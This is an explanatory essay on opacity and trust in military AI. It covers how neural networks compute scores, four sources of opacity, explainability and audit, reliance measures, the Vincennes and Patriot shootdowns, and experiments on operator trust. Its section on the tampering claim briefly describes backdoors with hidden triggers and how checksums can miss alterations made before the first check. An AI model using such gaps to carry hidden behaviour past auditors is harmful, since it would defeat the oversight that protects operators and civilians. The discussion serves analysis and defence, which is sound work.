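# Opacity and trust in military AI: operator reliance, tampering, explanation and audit

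## What makes a military AI system opaque

An AI system is opaque when the people who must judge its output cannot find out why the system produced it. Such a system is popularly called a black box. Armed forces now use AI to pick out objects in drone footage, propose targets, steer weapons and condense intelligence reports, and much of this software is opaque even to the engineers who built it. Operators, the people who act on the output, range from sensor crew members to commanders. If they cannot see the reasons for a recommendation, they may accept a bad one or reject a good one. Adversaries might also alter a system without its owners noticing. The usual response to both risks is to demand systems that people can explain and inspect, as the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has done since 2023.

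### Where AI enters a military decision

Image recognition was an early military use of AI. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its flagship AI programme, in 2017, and the imagery side now belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes detection software built into military analysts' everyday workflows. According to Lawfare, early users saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. The output was modest, and in 2026 an expert gave Good Morning America the example of a model from around 2019 that takes in drone imagery and reports 20 people in the photo.

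The software that grew out of the project, Maven Smart System, covers more of the steps leading to a strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the effects through surveillance feeds. Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends an action while a person formally decides.

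Drones also need AI because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still chose the final target groups on their screens. But each quadcopter could correct its flight path without a signal and could identify and rank targets with its own camera, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives onto what it finds), can reportedly detect and strike a target without an operator.

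Language models are the most recent addition to these systems. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that Maven Smart System has used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to turn intelligence reports into plain language for officers. The expert on Good Morning America said that such models add details to the count of 20 people, such as that none of them was there yesterday, that they have weapons, and that they are standing next to a vehicle with a known range. The result is close to a first draft of an intelligence report. An operator may be reading one model's description of a shape labelled by another model.

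### From pixels to a score

Nearly all of these systems rest on neural networks, and it helps to follow one input through one of them.

Take a single frame from a drone's camera with a truck in it. To the computer the frame is a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel. The network turns that list into one more number, a score for the label "military vehicle", by way of many small calculations in layers. Each small calculation, or unit, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive. If the total is negative, the unit passes on zero:

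a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Activations are recomputed for each image using the same weights.

Suppose a unit takes in three pixels, with brightness 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. Its weights are 1.5, −2.0 and 0.5, and its constant is −0.4. The total is 1.35 − 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.40 = 0.90, so the activation is also 0.90, and it becomes one of the inputs to the units in the next layer. A working network repeats this across thousands of units and often dozens of layers. The last layer produces a single total z, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts to a score between 0 and 1. If z is 2.3, the score is 0.91. The operator's screen shows a box around the truck with the words "vehicle, 91%".

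Someone with the weights and enough time could inspect every step of the computation and redo it by hand. The result would be a complete record of the arithmetic, but it would not include a reason for the output, such as "because it has a gun mount".

The system is opaque partly because of how its weights are set. People label a large set of example images. Training software runs each image through the network, measures the error L between the score and the label, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Training stops after many such shifts, when the scores are good. Nobody picked 1.5 as the weight for the first pixel; it is the value that remained after all the corrections. In a hand-written program, by contrast, a person chose the speed threshold of 300 knots, and an investigator can ask that person why.

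A weight also has no fixed meaning that someone could look up, because its effect depends on the rest of the picture. If the second pixel in the example brightens from 0.2 to 0.7, the total falls to −0.10 and the activation becomes zero. Small changes to the first pixel, which mattered before, now have no effect through this unit. Doubling all of this unit's weights and its constant, then halving the weights that the next layer applies to its output, also changes the numbers in the file but leaves the scores exactly the same.

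A patient reader could still work out what a system is doing when its input is only three pixels. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says the largest systems have trillions of weights and other learned parameters. It concludes that engineers cannot learn what such a system will do by inspecting it as they would inspect code.

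Language models use the same kind of arithmetic, taking in fragments of words instead of pixels and producing a score for each possible next fragment. The resulting text can include reasons for a conclusion, but the weights and activations that produced those reasons are as unreadable as the ones that produced the 91%.

### Four sources of opacity

Learned computation, which is what people usually mean by a "black box", is only one of the things that can keep an operator from knowing why a military AI system produced a particular output.

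Secrecy also makes military AI opaque. *The Double Black Box*, by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in Just Security, describes opaque AI inside a national security apparatus that is already closed to most outsiders, so Congress, courts and the public face one black box inside another. Deeks writes that users and even programmers generally cannot access the algorithms' internal processes. Strictly speaking, programmers can access every number but don't know what the numbers mean. With secrecy, someone may know the answer but be forbidden to share it. Commercial secrecy has the same effect. A military that buys a model without securing the right to inspect it may know less about the model than the vendor does.

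One reason for secrecy is that too much openness about how a system works could show attackers how to poison its data or interfere with its operation, as Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI. Marijan also expects that militaries will test their systems internally and that outside audits are unlikely.

A third source is lost provenance, the verifiable record of where a system's data, weights and updates came from. Military software changes hands, and Maven is an early example. Google's contract ended in 2019, but the project kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by a different company, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Lawfare's account shows how quickly a project can lose access to the people who remember how a model was made, though it doesn't suggest that records went missing. A Pentagon instruction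 that took effect in September 2026 addresses part of the problem. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams using AI to write or test software must now record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. The rule applies to software development and doesn't cover a targeting model's own training history.

The last source of opacity is lack of time. An operator who has forty seconds to decide cannot use a reason that would take an hour to find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the two teams handled similar numbers of targets over similar hours, human attention per target fell by a factor of a hundred. The loss of scrutiny was smaller, since many of the 2,000 were presumably moving information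 around rather than questioning it. The time pressure is also deliberate. In the US joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the interval between detecting a target and firing on it and to raise the tempo of operations, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The Pentagon also warns in the doctrine against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

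| Source of opacity | Who lacks the reason | What would supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned computation | Everyone, including the developer | A better science of what networks compute |
| Secrecy | Anyone without a clearance or contractual rights | Access |
| Lost provenance | Anyone who arrives after the records have gone | Records from the start; afterwards, at best a partial reconstruction |
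| Lack of time | The operator at the moment of decision | Fewer or slower decisions, or reasons that take seconds to read |

A single system can have all four kinds of opacity, so anyone who proposes a remedy has to say which kind it addresses. For example, declassifying a neural network does not make its learned computation easier to understand, and even a perfect scientific account of the network would not help an operator who has no time to read it.

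### What opacity is not

Writers on military AI often run opacity together with complexity, unpredictability and unreliability. Each of these can occur without it.

A system's complexity depends on how many parts it has and how they interact. An air traffic control program may have millions of lines of code, too many for one person to keep in mind, but a team can trace which lines ran to produce a given output and ask what each was for. A neural network is hard to understand partly because of its size, but more because its parts never had individual purposes.

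Unpredictability means that people cannot tell in advance what a system will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as separate demands on military AI, and a system can meet either without the other. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar emitters. That principle is easy to understand, but nobody can be sure at launch what the drone will hit, because that depends on who switches on a radar. An image classifier, by contrast, could be predictable but not understandable if it errs on a steady 2 per cent of frames for reasons nobody knows.

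A system can be unreliable, meaning that it fails to perform as required, without being opaque. The standard example is the Patriot air defence battery. In 1991 an error in a Patriot's timing software let an Iraqi Scud missile through at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers could find the fault afterwards because conventional software consists of explicit rules that they can follow step by step. According to the CNAS paper, incidents like this one led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for such software.

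*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes a readiness test for military AI and lists erratic output, lack of explainability, brittleness in new conditions and poor data as separate hazards. A target recogniser that works in clear weather but fails in fog is brittle, even if everyone understands why it fails.

These distinct properties are still related. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is. Even when opacity adds no errors, it removes one way of finding those that exist.

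### Explainability, interpretability and auditability

Three words name the things people want in place of opacity.

*Explainability* is the ability to give a user an understandable account of an output. The user might be a commander with only a minute to read it, so a good explanation is short and leaves out most of the computation. For the truck, the explanation might be a highlighted patch of the image or a note that the shape and the heat of the engine contributed most to the score.

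*Interpretability* is the study of what a model's internal computations do and how they cause its behaviour. Researchers examine the model's weights and activations, usually in a laboratory and without a deadline. They might find that a group of units activates for wheeled vehicles, then switch those units off to see whether the score drops.

*Auditability* is the ability of someone other than the operator to check a system and reconstruct its decisions from records, tests or internals. An inspector general can conduct an audit without understanding the network by replaying last month's detections against the stored images, and so can a laboratory by running 10,000 test images through the model.

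Official and academic sources define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. In the NIST framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and answers "how", while interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose and answers "why". An earlier report, NIST (2021), draws on experimental psychology to argue that the two are distinct requirements. Marijan's survey of the technical literature defines interpretability as the operator's grasp of how a model functions and why it decided as it did, and explainability as a sufficient technical understanding of how the system works. A requirement for "explainable" AI may therefore mean a sentence on a screen in one document and an understanding of how the system works in another.

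The best-known military requirement is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version calls for technologies and data sources in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but it doesn't settle what those terms mean. Read literally, "explainable by" means that the personnel must be able to explain the system. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) noted that the wording was new and connected it with the rise of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) since the original directive. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy.

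### Three test cases

A classified system might mark a *track* (a moving contact that sensors follow over time) as hostile if it is faster than a set speed, is descending, and does not answer an identification signal. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, classes rule-based software of this sort as "symbolic" AI and counts explainability among its strengths. A cleared engineer could explain any of the system's outputs in a sentence, but the system is opaque to a court without access to it and to a crew member who sees only the word "hostile". Because opacity depends on the person as well as the system, it makes little sense to call a system opaque without saying to whom.

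When a developer publishes a neural network's weights, anyone can download the file, run it on any number of images, alter it and compare the results, so auditability by testing is high. Yet nobody can say why the network scored the truck at 0.91, and its provenance may be as obscure as before, since publishing the weights does not disclose the training data. It is therefore a mistake in procurement debates to treat an open model as a transparent one.

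The hardest case is a person, such as an experienced radar analyst who judges a track hostile and, when asked why, says only that it looks wrong. The judgement comes from years of examples, through a process that no one, including the analyst, can read, so by the definition above it is opaque in much the same way as the network's score. There are no weights to examine, and the analyst may have made up an explanation given under pressure afterwards, in good faith. Commanders do have the analyst's record and training, the chance to cross-examine, and a person who can answer for the decision.

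Both machines and people are opaque, but they differ in other ways. The same model can run on a thousand screens at once, with the same fault on each, while human analysts have different weaknesses. An adversary who gains access to the weights file can also edit it precisely, which nobody can do to an analyst's memory. Whether these differences justify a stricter standard for machines is a long-running dispute.

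### The argument in full

The case against opaque military AI consists of three claims, and each depends on premises that its supporters do not always state.

The **reliance claim** holds that opacity prevents operators from relying on a system appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Nicholas Carroll gives a typical version in The Forge, a professional journal of the Australian defence department. A soldier's targeting system flags a building as holding enemy fighters, with high confidence. The soldier does not know whether the flag rests on foot traffic, infrared signatures or something else. Carroll argues that people in this position may defer to a system because it seems authoritative, or discard useful output because they distrust it, and that the black box distorts judgement either way. Step by step:

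- R1. Operators cannot check the reasons for an opaque system's output.
- R2. If they cannot check reasons, their reliance follows something other than correctness, such as a confident display, habit, or the memory of a recent mistake.
- R3. Operators whose reliance follows something other than correctness will follow some wrong outputs and override some right ones, often enough to matter.

The argument depends most on R2, which rests on the assumption that reasons are an operator's only good guide to correctness. A long record of results or a second sensor would be another kind of guide.

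The **tampering claim** holds that opacity makes tampering harder to detect and so more attractive. Tampering is a deliberate change to a system's inputs, training data, weights or running computation that makes it serve someone else's purpose. One form is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The premises are these:

- T1. Those who field an opaque system cannot tell normal processing from altered processing.
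- T2. Adversaries can reach the system and alter it to useful effect.
- T3. No other safeguard catches the alteration, so it persists.

T1 and T2 are in slight tension. If nobody understands the network, the adversary doesn't either, so the claim holds only if someone can usefully alter a model without understanding it. T3 is the premise people most often leave out. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, will detect any change to the weights since the last check, even if nobody knows what the weights mean, but it can't detect a change made before the first check.

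The **remedy claim** holds that explanation and auditing can repair both problems. Carroll's suggestion is a display that does more than call a vehicle hostile with 95 per cent confidence: it also lists the movement patterns, radio emissions and recent locations that contributed to the judgement. Carroll adds scrutiny of training data and its provenance, testing in varied environments, and continuous monitoring. Directive 3000.09 joins the two dangers in a single provision, which names both unintended engagements and interference by unauthorised parties, and asks for anti-tamper mechanisms alongside auditable and explainable technology. For the remedy to work, the following must be true:

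- M1. The explanation reports what actually caused the output.
- M2. Operators have the time and knowledge to use it, and it leads them to follow right outputs more often and wrong ones less.
- M3. Auditors get enough access, and have good enough methods, to find faults and alterations that matter.
- M4. Someone with authority acts on what the operators and auditors find.

M1 concerns learned computation, M2 partly concerns time, M3 involves secrecy and lost provenance, and M4 concerns organisation. Balis and O'Neill argue that solving the problems of data integrity and interpretability would not be enough to secure trust in military AI, because command structures, training and culture would also have to change.

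## What trust and reliance are, and when reliance is appropriate

The reliance claim concerns what operators do with a system's output, which is easy to confuse with how they feel about the system. Researchers who study automation distinguish the two. In a 2004 review that later work still builds on, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever the operator's attitude to it.

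A carrier launch shows the difference between trust and reliance. When a catapult sends a US Navy F/A-18 off the deck, the flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to get away safely, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. The Navy therefore tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick and monitor closely. A pilot who does this relies on the computer equally whether nervous or confident. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue against the idea that human control always makes a system safer.

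Trust also varies for reasons that have little to do with the system in question. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of research on military teams of people and machines, cites a global survey in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25 per cent in the United States. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, recordings of brain activity, or a count of how often people take a system's advice, though only the last of these measures reliance.

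### Calibration

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field its terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. People *misuse* automation when they rely on it too much, and *disuse* it when they neglect it even though it works. The pair's third term, *abuse*, is for designers and managers who automate a task without considering how that will affect the people left operating it.

The usual advice is to calibrate trust, which means matching it to what the system can do. Suppose a system labels aircraft as friend or foe and gets 90 out of 100 right. An operator who expects it to be right nine times in ten is well calibrated on average. But if 80 of those aircraft fly in clear air, where the system gets 78 right, and the other 20 fly in radar clutter, where it gets 12 right, the operator trusts it too much in clutter and slightly too little in clear air. Trust should also rise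 and fall with the system's real capability, a property Lee and See call resolution.

Better resolution helps, but an operator who knows that the system is right 60 per cent of the time in clutter still can't tell whether it is right about the aircraft now on the screen. An explanation of the individual output is supposed to help the operator judge that.

### Four outcomes

An operator can follow a system or override it, and the system can be right or wrong.

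| | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Operator follows** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance, which includes automation bias |
| **Operator overrides** | Under-reliance, which includes algorithm aversion | Appropriate reliance on oneself |

Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. It means following a system's output when available evidence shows the output is wrong. If a system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and every other source supports that label, an operator who acts on it makes a serious mistake but does not show automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. In errors of commission, people act on bad guidance. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the automation gave no alert. Errors of omission are harder to see afterwards because nobody acted.

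Algorithm aversion is one kind of under-reliance, in which the operator rejects a correct output because a machine produced it. An operator who overrides a correct label because a radio message contradicts it is also under-relying on the system, but not because of algorithm aversion. To show aversion, a researcher needs to know how the same person would have treated the same advice from a human.

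Nobody can meet the table's standard every time, because it classifies each decision by its outcome. An operator with no contrary evidence is sensible to follow a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, but some of those decisions will still fall in the top right-hand cell. Appropriate reliance should therefore be measured over many decisions.

### How much an operator can add

Two measures do this. An experimenter asks people for their own answer, shows them the system's, and lets them change their minds.

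Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the operator was wrong at first, the system was right, and the operator switched ÷ all cases in which the operator was wrong at first and the system was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the operator was right at first, the system was wrong, and the operator stood firm ÷ all cases in which the operator was right at first and the system was wrong

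Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and perfect reliance scores 1 on each. An operator who always follows the system gets an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

Return to the system that is right in 90 of 100 friend-or-foe calls, and add an operator who would be right in 80 without help. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 calls. Only the system is right in 18, only the operator in 8, and neither in 2. They disagree in 26 calls, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them must then be right. If the operator leaves agreements alone, the number of correct calls is

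72 + 18 × RAIR + 8 × RSR

| How the operator settles disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Correct calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the system | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Never follows the system | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85 |
| Always picks the right answer | 1 | 1 | 98 |

An explanation that helps the operator choose between the two answers can therefore add at most 8 correct calls to what always following the system achieves, and it can also lower the score. Suppose the explanations let the operator catch 6 of the system's 8 correctable errors, but also lead the operator to override the system in 7 of the 18 disagreements where it is right, because its explanations look weak. The score is then 72 + 11 + 6 = 89, one less than from always following the system. In any disagreement, the odds start at 18 to 8 in the system's favour, so an override is justified only if the explanation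 shown is at least 2.25 times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right.

The operator can achieve half of the possible gain without any explanation. If the operator is right 80 per cent of the time in both clear air and clutter, following the system in clear air gives 78 correct calls and ignoring it in clutter gives another 16, for a total of 94. The operator only has to know where the system tends to fail. This counts against the assumption in premise R2 that reasons are the only good guide to correctness.

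The example probably overstates how often the operator would catch the system's errors, because someone looking at the same poor radar picture will tend to make the same mistakes. If the operator were also wrong in all ten cases where the system is wrong, an explanation would add nothing. The score also counts all errors equally, whereas a commander may well accept a few more missed enemies to avoid shooting down one airliner.

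Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, applied both measures to a security task. They asked 57 people with some background in AI to audit 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right on 14 alerts and wrong on 6. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, a second had a dashboard of explanatory charts, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence as the charts.

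| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Share of decisions correct | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose with explanations, but a participant who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 0.70. The explanations mostly moved people towards a system that was usually right, and when it was wrong they gave up their own correct answers far more often. Their stated trust did not reflect the difference between the two interfaces, at 4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard. The RSR figures are rough because each rests on at most six alerts per person, and individual scores varied widely.

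### The USS Vincennes, 1988

Two air-defence disasters that predate deep learning offer real decisions on which to test these concepts. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to weapons control. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin present the case as harmful algorithm aversion. In their account, which is a common one, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output.

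The official record contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The ship's computers held accurate data that fitted an airliner: a position, a course, a speed, a steadily rising altitude and a transponder code in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran, and the crew then wrongly relabelled it as an F-14 fighter.

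The F-14 label came from a stray signal. The identification supervisor saw a code in Mode II, a military transponder mode, that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the shared civil and military airfield that the airliner had just left. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track, but the console kept collecting transponder replies from around the airfield because an operator had to move the collection area by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried signals unusually far.

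Reports then came in that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it was climbing until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The officer who advised Captain William Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console directly in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. This was also over-reliance, but on colleagues rather than a machine.

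Nobody has fully explained the false reports. The investigators suspected stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have made up their minds bend new data to fit. In the history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, attributes them to a reused track number. Aegis first called the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. 4474 was then reassigned to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so when Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got described the jet. The inquiry's timeline lends this some support. About two minutes before launch, an operator called up 4474, by then an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported a speed of 445 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 385.

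The Vincennes counts as under-reliance in the table of outcomes, but it fits awkwardly because Aegis had made no recommendation to override. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But the crew misread those data or didn't look at them, and nothing in the record suggests that they discounted them because they came from a machine. Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. The head of US Central Command thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since an unidentified aircraft that kept closing and ignored warnings would have looked dangerous anyway. The military was investigating itself, and Cox notes that it at first withheld the fact that the cruiser had entered Iranian waters. The flight data are better supported, because witnesses on Sides corroborated them.

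While the Aegis ship's crew made too little use of the system's data, the captain of the nearby Sides made the opposite error and deferred to the system's reputation. According to Cox, he judged the contact to be an airliner from its steady climb and lack of fighter radar emissions, but assumed that the Aegis ship had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment.

Very little about Aegis was opaque to its engineers. Analysts at a naval laboratory used the tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second, including the buttons that operators pressed. But Rogers could not see what he needed. His large display could not show altitude in real time, he was in a gunfight with Iranian boats, and he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The supervisor had no clear sign that the Mode II code came from somewhere else. The Department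 of Defense inquiry therefore recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screen and a setting that keeps the transponder readout on the selected aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen, as CNAS recounts. Patriot had classified one aircraft as an incoming ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reviewed the system's performance. Its full report is classified, but according to the public summary, the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

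The board still judged Patriot a substantial success against the threat it was there to stop. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and none did any damage. But those nine missiles shared the sky with some 41,000 coalition sorties. Two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, which looks like excellent reliability. They also amount to two of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged, in line with the figure of 18 per cent of engagements given by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A crew that has just seen a hostile label needs a number more like the second one. (Even that is imperfect, because it leaves out any false labels that crews caught in time.)

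Crews had few ways to tell which labels were false. According to MIT Technology Review, they saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen at the control station. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and links to other radars and command posts were so weak that a battery could be, in the board's words, "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

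This was plainly over-reliance. It is harder to say whether it was automation bias, because the public summary does not show that the crews ignored evidence against the label. They followed their training. Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse fits better, since the people who chose the procedure had reason to know its weakness. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a July 2003 briefing in which the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises in the region. The board was puzzled that there had never been the will to fix such a familiar fault.

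As with Aegis, the software followed rules that people had written, and engineers with access could trace them. But the system was opaque to the crew, who saw its conclusion and had little to check it against. The institution knew that identification was unreliable but kept a procedure that depended on it.

The Army briefing recommended running the batteries manually, and the board asked for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Going by the arithmetic of the 100 calls, operators add something only when they are right and the system is wrong. That will rarely happen if the crew has the same radar picture and faulty identification signals as the system, and no outside contact. Better links to other sensors, which the board also wanted, would give the crew independent information. The board said heavy missile attacks would require a system designed for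 automatic operation, but in 2003 friendly aircraft outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

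## Whether soldiers trust opaque systems too much or too little

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries erred in opposite directions, and a few accidents are not enough to establish which error soldiers are more prone to. Most writers on military AI expect soldiers to trust it too much. Legal and ethical scholars often assume, frequently without empirical evidence, that officers who review an AI's targets will approve them automatically, as Shereshevsky notes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). In experiments with Israeli military personnel, West Point cadets and Australian officer cadets, participants in all three groups were mostly reluctant to rely on the AI. But in both cadet experiments the AI was wrong so often that ignoring it was reasonable.

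### A replica targeting system in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closest to a real targeting decision. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system in military use, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in security technologist Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants decided whether to approve strikes, some using intelligence from the AI system and others using intelligence from human officers.

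An outline of the project, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, described two possible results. Participants might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes. In the study, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human analysts, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

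Because the experiment compares a machine source with a human one, it tests for algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which the Vincennes record could not do. It provides less evidence about whether anyone made a mistake, because refusing a strike is under-reliance only if the strike was justified, and an approval rate doesn't show whether it was. The finding about automation bias means only that participants did not defer to the system more than to intelligence officers. A participant who approved every recommendation, whatever its source, would show no gap on this comparison either.

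Shereshevsky writes that giving participants more detail "eliminated the gap between the groups". According to the more cautiously worded abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

Those features appear to have shown the source data but not the model's reasoning. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, says the second experiment used strike scenarios with three points of source data, and concludes that trust was greater when people could see the inputs. In the earlier truck example, this would be like showing an operator the drone image, a heat reading and a report of where the truck had been, but not how the network had turned them into a score of 0.91.

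So the participants came to treat the AI more like a human analyst, even though its learned computation was as opaque as before. They had something to judge for themselves, which a well-organised intelligence file would also have given them. It is less clear that they judged better. Approving more of the strikes the system recommended is an improvement only if those strikes should have been approved. To test that, an experimenter would have to include some recommendations that the source data contradicted and count how many the participants caught.

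### The aircraft task

The West Point experiment does include wrong advice. Its design comes from a survey in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which International Studies Quarterly published in 2024. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. Participants gave an answer, received an adviser's verdict, and could then change their answer.

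The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing, and was either right or wrong, at random. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants had no advice and their first answer was final. Neither kind of adviser gave reasons, so the human analyst was as opaque to the participant as the algorithm.

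Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how this varied with background in AI, which they measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answers in 20 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

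The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks. People can switch from a wrong answer to a right one, so the peak shows the most reliance but not necessarily the most over-reliance. The statistical model behind the curve also barely predicts who will switch. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect prediction, is 0.007.

### West Point cadets against civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

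| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Score for trust in AI | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Changed answer, all advisers | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| AI adviser | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| Human adviser | 0.061 | 0.111 |
| Adviser described as well tested | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 0.046 | 0.114 |

Trust and reliance came apart here. The cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians for trust in AI but changed their answers only about half as often. (The score combines seven statements and hides some disagreement. On balance civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, and cadets disagreed.)

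Cadets barely distinguished between an AI adviser and a human one, but they switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Neither difference was significant among the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in service, since thoroughly tested systems should be more accurate. It didn't help the cadets in the experiment, because the researchers had made advisers right equally often whether or not they were described as well tested.

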